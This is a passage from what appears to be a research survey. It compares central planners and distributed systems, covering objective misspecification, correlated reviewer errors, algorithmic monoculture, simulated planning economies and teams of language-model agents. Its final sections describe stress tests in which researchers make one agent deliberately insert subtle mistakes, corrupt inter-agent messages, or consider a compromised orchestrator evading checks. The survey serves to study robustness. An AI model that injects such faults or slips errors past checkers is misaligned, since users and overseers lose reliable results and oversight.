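One remedy is to specify the objective more completely. Marklund and colleagues calculate the minimum information about people's preferences that this requires. The minimum grows when acceptable outcomes are rarer, and when any particular outcome is less likely to be achievable, because the objective must then cover more alternatives. In one illustrative case, optimising an arbitrary objective yields at most 0.001 on their scale, the acceptable level is 0.5, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The minimum is then about 4 million bits.

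That is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more information, since describing one acceptable future for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of such futures. But their proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rest. To the extent that human preferences follow broader patterns, designers may need much less information.

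Robust optimisation protects against errors in the data. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the designer choose how cautious to be by limiting how many uncertain numbers may take their worst values at once. The designer then looks for the best plan that still works within that limit. Suppose a truck makes ten stops that normally take 10 minutes each but can take 15. A schedule with no protection allows 100 minutes for the stops, protection against three slow stops takes 115, and full protection takes 150. On ordinary days, the truck wastes the added time. The method covers only the uncertainties the designer has listed, so it would not help residents whom the objective omits.

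A designer can also limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues analyse penalising a system for departing from harmless default behaviour. They prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about people's preferences is enough to build an objective that improves on the default, provided the penalty is strong enough. The proof does not specify how strong the penalty must be. In the recommender example, the best time to stop is when all four scores reach 5, but designers who can't measure well-being would not know when to stop.

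Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the machine to change any attribute that the objective omits. This prevents the decline, but it can block improvements. The recommender would have to keep diversity and well-being at 7, which would leave no resources for raising revenue or engagement, so welfare would stay at 16 instead of reaching 20. The designers would also need to identify every attribute the machine must leave alone.

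Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose revising the objective repeatedly. At each review, people include the attributes that currently add the most welfare per unit of resources. In the recommender, those are revenue and engagement at first, but their advantage shrinks as the four scores converge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps improve welfare if the machine does not reduce omitted attributes for no gain. Without that assumption, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

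The machine must also work slowly enough for people to notice changes and respond before it has gone too far, and they must be free to change its objective. Revisions can bring back the problem of false reports, because stakeholders who know that the weights can change have a reason to exaggerate how badly the current ones treat them.

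## How faults spread in central and distributed systems

A central optimiser can break down even when it has good information, honest reports and the right objective, and everyone who depends on it then stops at once. In a distributed system, no single breakdown stops everyone, but an agent that acts on its own judgement may have nobody to catch its mistakes.

### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to organise people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, several decision-makers can each approve a project alone, so an inventor whom one bank turns down can try another. Nobody lies or pursues a private aim, so the comparison isolates the effect of honest mistakes.

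Suppose two reviewers err independently, and each accepts a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If one approval is enough, a good project is turned down only when both reviewers reject it, so it is accepted with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If both must approve, that probability is 0.8² = 0.64.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
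| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

Adding a compulsory central check to a local approval stops 70% of the bad projects that the local reviewer would have let through, but also 20% of the good ones. Whether to require approval from both reviewers or just one depends on how much a bad project loses compared with what a good one gains. If half of all projects are good, requiring both approvals works better when a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, and requiring just one works better when it loses half as much. The two rules do equally well when the loss is about 76% of the gain.

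Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees and the cost of each evaluation to the comparison. In the table, a majority of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one reviewer, but the extra reviews add to the cost. When one of the reviewers is a machine, its designers can also choose which mistake it makes more often. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a proposal for combining human and machine judgements, is partly based on this idea.

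### One hub or ten suppliers

Suppose a town can buy all its goods from one hub, which fails and delivers nothing 1% of the time, or buy a tenth from each of ten independent suppliers, which each fail 5% of the time. The last column of the table adds a common cause, such as a flood, that stops all ten suppliers 2% of the time.

| | One hub | Ten independent suppliers | Ten suppliers with a common cause |
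|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of goods lost | 1% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Chance of losing anything | 1% | 40% | 41% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 1% | 0.006% | 2% |
| Chance of losing everything | 1% | 1 in 10 trillion | 2% |

The hub has a lower average loss than the independent suppliers, but it is far more likely to leave the town with nothing. The average is the right measure only if losing everything is exactly ten times as bad as losing a tenth. If the damage instead grows with the square of the number of missing tenths, because the town can get by with nine tenths of its goods but not with none, the average damage is 1 for the hub and 0.725 for the independent suppliers.

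The common cause removes this advantage. It raises the average damage from 0.725 to 2.7 and makes the ten suppliers worse than the hub in every row of the table. Spare capacity does not solve the problem. If each supplier can produce an eighth of what the town needs, two can fail without causing a shortage, and the average loss for independent suppliers falls from 5% to 0.16%. With the common cause, the average loss is still 2.2%.

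A hub that keeps working can also spread mistakes. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) simulates numbered agents who start in a random order and must line up by number. In the central version, they report their numbers to a coordinator, who assigns the places. If agent 3 falsely reports 5, it gets place 5. Agent 5 must then go elsewhere, perhaps to place 7, which displaces agent 7. In the decentralised version, neighbours compare numbers and swap places, so a false report misplaces only the two agents involved.

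The coordinator produced a worse order on average, and its results varied more between runs, but it finished in one step, while the neighbours had 1,000. The neighbours also reported their numbers again at every comparison, which gave them many chances to undo a mistake, whereas the coordinator asked each agent only once. A coordinator that checked again whenever two agents claimed the same place might do much better. Veetil also suggests, without testing it, that prices make markets faster but less robust to such errors, because a mistake in one place then affects plans far away.

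Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time under centralisation, where one person's good or bad judgement affects many appointments.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Correlated failure occurs when many parts fail at once from a shared cause. It weakens checking as well as supply. Suppose that, half of the time, one of the two reviewers copies the other. Each approval rule then gives less protection against the error it was chosen to prevent. If both must approve, they accept 19.5% of bad projects instead of 9%. If either may approve, they accept 88% of good projects instead of 96%.

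Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved this for a model in which a shared factor influences every reviewer's judgement. They also showed that adding more reviewers cannot remove the shared error. If each reviewer is right with probability p, which must be above one half, and the underlying judgements have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the following limit as the number of reviewers grows:

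Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and possible misconceptions. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. With p = 0.8, the limit is then 14%, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. Three independent reviewers would be wrong 10% of the time, so they would beat any number of reviewers this correlated. Asking one model several times barely helped, since its answers had a median correlation of 1.00.

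In Li and Hai's tests, however, most of the improvement over majority voting came from choosing the number of required approvals according to the loss each of the two mistakes would cause. This cut losses by about 13%, and also allowing for correlation raised the reduction to about 16%.

Other studies find that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not bring more diversity. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical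 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A vote can therefore waste knowledge the group has. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that such shared errors will make firms more fragile as they adopt AI agents.

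### Algorithmic monoculture

Competing firms can also choose to share a source of error. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rely on its own recruiter or on a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

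Suppose there are three candidates, one good and two worth nothing to the firms. Each recruiter independently ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

| | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their recruiters | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its recruiter | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
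| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. When the shared ranking fails to put the good candidate first, the firm that chooses second finds her only half the time, compared with 70% of the time if it had used a separate recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. The loss can occur without the algorithm breaking down or meeting an unexpected situation.

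They proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result, provided two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, sharing the algorithm is better than using two recruiters once it ranks the good candidate first more than 76% of the time.

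The loss also has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible total is at most twice the equilibrium total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The main condition is roughly that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate this condition by any amount, the loss can be arbitrarily large. In the example, the best total is only 7% higher than the equilibrium total.

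These totals include the firms' gains but not the effects on applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When every firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' decisions had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models' agreement was not an error.

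### Random faults and targeted attacks

Choices made separately can produce hubs as well as shared errors. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes have roughly the same number of links. The other grows node by node, and each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs without anyone planning it.

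When 5% of the nodes in the hub network failed at random, the average distance between the rest did not change, because most of the failed nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the distance. In the even network, targeted removal did little more damage than random failure. Albert and colleagues also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the network broke apart when about 3% of the best-connected nodes were gone. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* describes a similar contrast in networks of species.

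A market in which every buyer prefers the most popular supplier can therefore come to depend on a few firms, much as a planned system depends on its centre. Surviving ordinary breakdowns would not be evidence that it could survive a deliberate attack on those firms. However, the network experiments measure only connections. The remaining nodes cannot build new links or become overloaded, and a longer path is not always a serious loss.

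### A hub that checks

A hub can also contain errors. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and checks or combines their results. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple model of its effect. Each of n agents completes one part of a job and makes an error with probability p. The job fails if any error remains at the end, and the orchestrator catches a share d of the errors. The chance of failure is:

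without checking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

with checking: 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

When errors are rare, these probabilities are close to np and np(1 − d), so an orchestrator that catches half the errors roughly halves the failures. In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change and each has a 10% error rate. A reviewer who catches half the errors cuts the chance of failure from 27.1% to 14.3%.

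The model assumes that the agents err independently and that the orchestrator catches the same share of errors in every part of the job. It also assumes that the orchestrator never breaks down, spoils good work or rejects it. If the reviewer in the example ruined more than about 15% of jobs, the team would do better without a reviewer.

The share of errors caught, d, also depends on how different the checker is from the agents it checks. Suppose an orchestrator catches 80% of the errors it would not make itself, but none of the errors it would make. If it would also make half of the agents' errors, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and 17% of the three-part jobs fail instead of 6%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of problem in language models used as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared wrong answers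 as correct. Banu warns against estimating d from measured error rates in agent teams, because those rates combine many tasks and designs.

### Separating checking from routing

If one orchestrator both assigns and approves work, all work stops when it breaks down, and nothing else catches its errors while it runs. It is safer to give the two jobs to different components. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) proposes a design in which some agents plan, others carry out the plans, and separate critics can veto work at several stages. Like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, this design also rejects good work. If three critics each pass 80% of good work and err independently, only 51% gets past all three, so extra vetoes make sense mainly where a bad action would do serious damage.

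The system also needs another way to route work if the hub fails. If a hub fails 1% of the time and an independent backup fails 5% of the time, both are down 0.05% of the time. If they share a power supply that fails 0.5% of the time, that rises to about 0.55%. A crude backup with its own power supply may therefore protect the system better than an exact copy of the hub that shares the hub's supply.

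Work sent by the second path should bypass the router but still be checked. If agents can send rejected work to another checker, it needs approval from only one checker instead of both, and in the earlier example the share of bad projects accepted rises from 9% to 51%. A backup checker should therefore take over only when the main one is out of service.

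## Simulated economies with a planner

Each model so far isolates one problem, such as selfish routing, false reports or a broken hub. A simulated economy can combine several problems and run the same population with and without central control. But the programmer decides what the planner and the firms can see and do, and those choices can determine whether central planning or competition performs better.

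### A benchmark that the planner always wins

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in computer-generated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner sets the output of every sector. In the markets, each firm bases its output on its expected profit margin, and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. The second market has steadier prices and more reserve supply than the first. Disturbances include noisy data, cyberattacks, corruption and disrupted transport. A separate program adds up 11 kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality between groups of consumers, and rights violations.

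The planner uses a production matrix, which lists how much of each sector's output the other sectors use. If households want 100 tonnes of coal and steelmakers need another 40, the planner orders 140. Its demand estimates are off by about 3% on average.

| | Planner | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, 5 holdout economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
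| Average loss, 100 further economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Essential demand left unmet in a fuel shortage | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat both markets in every economy. Fernández Salguero also had a program search for disturbances that would make the planner do worse than the second market. It found none, but it took only 18 steps from a single starting point for each of five types of economy. In the closest case, an economy short of capacity, the planner's loss was 0.237 and the second market's was 0.318.

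He does not conclude that planning is better, because the benchmark gives the planner several advantages:

- Only the planner uses the production matrix. Firms do not buy inputs from one another, so they cannot pass demand along the supply chain.
- In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (41%) have no firm. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and no firm can move into an empty one. The planner sets a target for every sector.
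- The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the planner does.
- The planner has a rule that raises essential supply towards 94% of demand where capacity allows, and the scoring gives essential demand extra weight. The markets have no such rule.
- The planner receives local information that, on Hayek's argument, a centre would struggle to collect.

The missing production matrix also helps the firms in one way, since they can produce without obtaining inputs. But the scoring program compares the planner's total output with consumer demand, without subtracting what other industries use. If a shock cut coal output from 140 tonnes to 110, the program would record no shortage, even though steelmakers would use 40 tonnes and leave only 70 for households.

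The empty sectors can't explain the whole gap. If 41% of essential sectors had no firm during the fuel shortage and delivered nothing, the others would still have had to leave about 63% of demand unmet to bring average unmet demand to 78%. The planner met 92% of essential demand under similar capacity limits, so the firms' fixed rules probably held down output even where firms existed.

Running more economies does not remove these advantages, because the same program generates every economy. Four of the five types of holdout economy also appear in training.

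In the benchmark's test of false reports, every participant exaggerates at once. Each participant's allocation depends on its report relative to the average, so much of the exaggeration cancels out. An incorruptible auditor then penalises most of the liars. The test therefore does not show whether one participant can gain by lying while the others are honest, which is what matters for a planner.

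### A local energy market

Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, simulated eight electricity users and producers, including a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm. Each has a battery and trades every hour with the others or with the grid operator. Programs learned how to trade by trial and error under three arrangements:

- **Central control:** one program sees everyone's private data and makes every decision.
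- **Central training, local decisions:** a program that sees everything helps the agents learn, but each then trades using only what it can observe.
- **Local learning:** each agent learns and trades on its own.

Even the local learners differ from ordinary competitors, because each agent's reward includes a bonus that grows with the health of the whole system and with the agent's own contribution to it. All the agents also see system-wide indicators, such as congestion, which somebody has to compute and publish.

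The table shows the best-performing learning algorithm for each arrangement. The balance is local supply minus local demand, so a negative figure means the agents depend on the wider grid.

| | Central control | Central training, local decisions | Local learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported welfare | $33,023 | $21,210 | $44,545 |
| Average price ($ per unit) | 111 | 119 | 254 |
| Share of energy traded locally | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
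| Average balance (kWh) | −4.5 | +46.5 | −58.0 |
| Standard deviation of balance (kWh) | 57.4 | 93.5 | 39.1 |

Local learning had the highest reported welfare, but Salazar-Peña and colleagues attribute this to inflated producer surplus. Without a coordinator to guarantee supply, agents bid aggressively for the energy they needed, and sellers gained from the high prices. Welfare also varied far more than under central control and sometimes fell almost to zero.

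The formula for welfare adds to the problem. Salazar-Peña and colleagues describe welfare as consumer plus producer surplus but calculate it as price times quantity, which is sales revenue. Suppose each unit of energy is worth 300 to the buyer and costs the seller 50. Trading 100 units at a price of 110 creates a surplus of 25,000 and scores 11,000 under their formula. Trading 50 units at 250 creates only half that surplus but scores 12,500.

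The study's main claim is that local learning reached 91.7% of the central benchmark's coordination, but direct comparisons give different figures. Local learning earned 95% of the central arrangement's average reward and 99% of its highest reward. Its coordination score, which tracks the balance of supply and demand, was 0.7, or 78% of the central arrangement's 0.9. Local learning was also fragile. With a different algorithm, its average reward fell from 2,998 to 55, while central control still earned 3,140.

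Local learning's one clear advantage was the steadiest balance. The agents never exported energy to the grid, and a grid operator can plan for a constant shortfall more easily than for large swings. This result held with forecast errors of up to 30%, but the experiment did not include a failed controller or false indicators, so it didn't test the single point of failure that Salazar-Peña and colleagues cite as a reason to avoid central control. They also object that central control exposes participants' private data and needs too much computing time. With the algorithm that worked best for both, training 34 agents took only slightly longer under central control (159 minutes) than under local learning (149 minutes).

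### Planners that learn to set taxes

A centre can also leave production and trade to individuals and control only taxes. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a tax planner and a group of taxpayers together. The taxpayers differ in skill and earn money by gathering materials, trading and building houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally. Each taxpayer tries to maximise its own after-tax income minus the effort of working.

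The planner maximised one of two welfare functions, either an average of everyone's utility that gave more weight to people with low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity. The main comparison was with a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in a simpler economy that lasts one period. With four taxpayers, the learned taxes improved on the formula by 8% on the first measure and 12% on the second. *The AI Economist* (2021), a preprint of the same work, reports gains of 2% and 8.6% with ten taxpayers.

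The taxpayers learned to lower their tax by varying their income over time. Suppose the tax rate is 40% on the first 100 of income and 10% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, while someone who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 50. The learned taxes outperformed the formula despite this behaviour. However, taxpayers could not hide income from the planner, so the experiment did not test false reports.

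The planner's advantage was smaller with real people. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the study, reported that in simulation the planner achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than existing policies. When paid human participants replaced the simulated taxpayers, the trade-off was similar to that under Saez's formula, although the welfare measure that favours low incomes was higher. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to real economies. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a tax planner built on a language model also beat Saez's formula in simulation.

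### Learned allocators tested on people

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that uses neural networks to design auctions, taxes and other rules for people. In the largest experiment here, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an allocator to manage a shared pool for groups of four players (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*).

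The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the allocator distributes units from it, and each player returns some and keeps the rest. Every unit returned adds 1.4 units to the pool. If the allocator hands out all 200, the players must return about 143 to refill it, so with equal shares of 50, each can keep about 14. If one player returns nothing, the other three must return 95% of their shares. If two return nothing, the pool shrinks even if the other two return everything.

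Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games and trained virtual players to imitate the people in them. They then trained the allocator on the virtual players to maximise the total that players kept. They compared the allocator with three fixed rules in games with new people. One rule gave equal shares, another gave shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and the third mixed the two. Forty groups played under each rule, for up to 40 rounds. Inequality is measured on a scale where 0 means that everyone kept the same amount.

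| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60%, none with all four players still active | just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65%, over half of them with all four still active | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares encouraged players to let others refill the pool. Proportional shares permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing, because a player with no units has nothing to return. The learned allocator also excluded such players, but usually let them back in after a few rounds. It also adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. Its players kept about 150% more in total than players under proportional shares, the best of the fixed rules.

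Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the learned one. It worked equally well and was more popular with players. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), an earlier study by Koster's group, aimed directly for popularity by searching for a rule that players would prefer for sharing out a public fund. The players started with different amounts of money and contributed to the fund over ten rounds. Their contributions declined under a rule that shared the fund equally.

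The 2025 experiment compared only central rules, so it shows that some central allocators are much better than others but does not show whether central allocation beats competition. The players could not talk, make agreements or punish one another, although Koster and colleagues acknowledge that such tools often help people to sustain shared resources. Group size, the maximum pool and the 40% growth rate stayed fixed. The allocator also saw exactly what each player returned, so players could not misreport it.

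### What a fair simulation needs

Fernández Salguero proposes a redesign of his benchmark and expects that the planner would then win less consistently. Firms and the planner would use the same technology, and both would need coal to make steel, and time and money to build a factory. Firms could enter sectors that had no producer. The scoring program would count only the goods that reached consumers, and would derive each side's rights violations from what that side actually did.

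Each participant should also start with only the information it would have in reality. Households know their needs and firms know their equipment, but a planner has to pay for reports, surveys or sensors to learn about both. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (Meriaux, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this in a narrower problem. Robots set up communication networks in 1,500 simulated spaces, and neither the central nor the local method began with a map. The local method was competitive with the central one, but the robots shared a single goal, so the comparison does not extend to rivals.

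A fair simulation also separates the effect of central control from the effect of the planner's particular rules. A market can protect essential supplies too, through strategic reserves or emergency purchases by public bodies. Running both the planner and the market with and without such protection would show how much of the gap in unmet essential demand, 8% against 78%, comes from the planner's priority rule.

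The shocks should be new to both the planner and the market. Fernández Salguero suggests that an independent team design some of them after both sets of rules are final. They could include different supply networks or several inputs failing together. Even a small change can be a useful test. If the growth rate in Koster and colleagues' game fell from 40% to 20%, players would have to return 83% of what they received to keep the pool steady, instead of 71%, a situation absent from the allocator's training. Because averages can hide rare disasters, researchers should also report the worst outcomes and which groups suffer them.

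Participants must also be free to mislead the planner. Each should be able to search for its most profitable false report while the others stay honest, and groups should be able to coordinate their lies or bribe the auditor. Firms in the market must likewise be free to fix prices together and deceive their customers.

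## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Developers build teams of language-model agents for jobs such as analysing a company's finances or repairing a program. The agents in a team share one goal, so experiments on these teams compare ways of coordinating and do not test competition. Only the user's interests count, and experiments usually measure welfare as the share of tasks the team completes.

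A shared goal doesn't guarantee cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents had instructions to help each other and lost nothing by doing so. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

### Five ways to organise the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who measured correlated errors.) A journal version followed, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 configurations across five structures:

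- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent team:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Orchestrated team:** an orchestrator divides the work among three agents, checks what they return and combines it.
- **Debating team:** three agents exchange arguments for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid team:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

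Every structure had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The table gives average success rates for five of the six task sets and for all six together. It leaves out hybrid teams, which averaged 45.2%.

| Tasks | Single | Independent | Orchestrated | Debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
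| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| All six sets | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% |

The results range from 80.8% better than a single agent, for orchestrated teams on financial analysis, to 70% worse, for independent teams on planning. Financial questions split easily into parts. One agent can read the news and regulatory announcements while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations.

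The steps in the planning tasks have to be done in order. To build a wall in the game, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in place and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. The team then spent much of its budget on messages.

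Orchestrated teams clearly beat debating teams only on financial analysis, and their averages over all six sets were almost equal. Both took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The orchestrator didn't need to be the strongest member. In web research with mixed teams of Anthropic models, a weaker orchestrator with stronger workers scored 42%, compared with 37% for a stronger orchestrator with weaker workers. Mixed teams of OpenAI and Google models showed smaller or similar differences in the same direction.

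### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues estimate how much extra work comes from failures of coordination by using the amount of text in a team's trace, which is the record of everything the agents wrote and did. A single agent scores 1 on this measure of "trace-level" error amplification. They report scores of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for debating teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for orchestrated teams.

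Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, orchestrated teams 54% and single agents 53%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, so the 17.2 figure is not a ratio of task failure rates.

Checking reduced some mistakes. Agents sometimes ignored a fact that the team had already established, and the rate of these omissions was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in debating teams and 8.3% under an orchestrator. Under a fixed budget, though, coordination can use enough resources to cancel the benefit of catching mistakes.

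Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the capability of the language model, the task and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own. Each structure has a single amplification score for all tasks, so the effect of amplification is hard to separate from other differences between the structures.

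The predictive model was better at ranking structures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best structure in 87% of held-out cases. For each of three newer language models tested on web research, however, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best.

### Strong agents gain little from teammates

How well a single agent did alone best predicted whether a team would help. Once one agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents usually didn't improve results. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but coordination still adds overhead.

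Among the three newer models, GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the web research tasks alone, and its best team solved 48%. Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 34% alone, and its best team solved 48%.

For software repair and command-line work, the 45% threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the combinations of model and task set that Kim and colleagues checked. The two task sets had only 20 tasks each, so individual scores are imprecise. Some results did not fit the threshold. Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on office work, although single agents were well above the threshold, and orchestrated teams did 19% worse on command-line tasks, although single agents were below it. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a structure rather than a universal principle.

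Other researchers report larger losses from teamwork in programming. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

All of these results describe normal conditions. If a single agent develops a fault, it has no colleague to notice.

### When an agent is faulty

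Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each team unreliable and measured the effect. They first released the study in 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between team structures is still informative.

The researchers used six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In a flat team, the agents talk as equals. In a hierarchy, some agents discuss the problem and another has a higher role, as when two debaters argue before a judge. Without the other agents knowing, the researchers either instructed one agent to make subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

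Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but still ranks them as the most resilient. Huang and colleagues attribute this resilience to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same problem. A judge can compare one debater's wrong answer with the other debater's, whereas the tester at the end of a chain has only one program to examine.

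Two systems per structure is a small sample, and the systems also differ in size, roles, instructions and tasks. One of the chains and one of the flat teams only wrote code, and faults lowered scores most for code. The average drop was 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for mathematics and about 5 for translation and for judging texts.

In a further test by Huang and colleagues, checking seemed to matter more than hierarchy. A chain of agents that normally scored 76.2 on code fell to 43.3 when its coder was faulty. The researchers then kept the chain but told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector to review and correct all messages. The score rose to 75.0.

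In the main tests, the faulty agent was always a worker, never the judge. A compromised orchestrator is likely to do more damage than a compromised worker. Huang and colleagues found larger losses when the fault was in an agent that assigns work.

### When a message goes missing

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. Some messages never arrived or arrived too late, and others were incomplete, altered or out of date. The researchers ran more than 29,000 trials with three recent models on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair.

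Their results seem to contradict the earlier study. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, hierarchies 3.2% and chains 3.3%.

The team structures that Zhou and colleagues built differ in how evidence reaches the agent that makes the final decision, which is not obvious from their names. In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, which sends evidence to a verifier, which reports to the final agent. The flat team is the same chain with an added direct path for the worker's evidence to reach the final agent. The hierarchy has one supervisor and one worker, so all the evidence travels along a single path.

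The direct path also bypassed the fault by design. When the worker's evidence failed to arrive by the normal route, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two types. The gap was about 42 points when a fault altered the evidence on that route, but less than one point when the fault occurred before the two paths separated. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test occurred after the paths separated, so the 53.0% figure reflects a set of faults that favoured the flat team.

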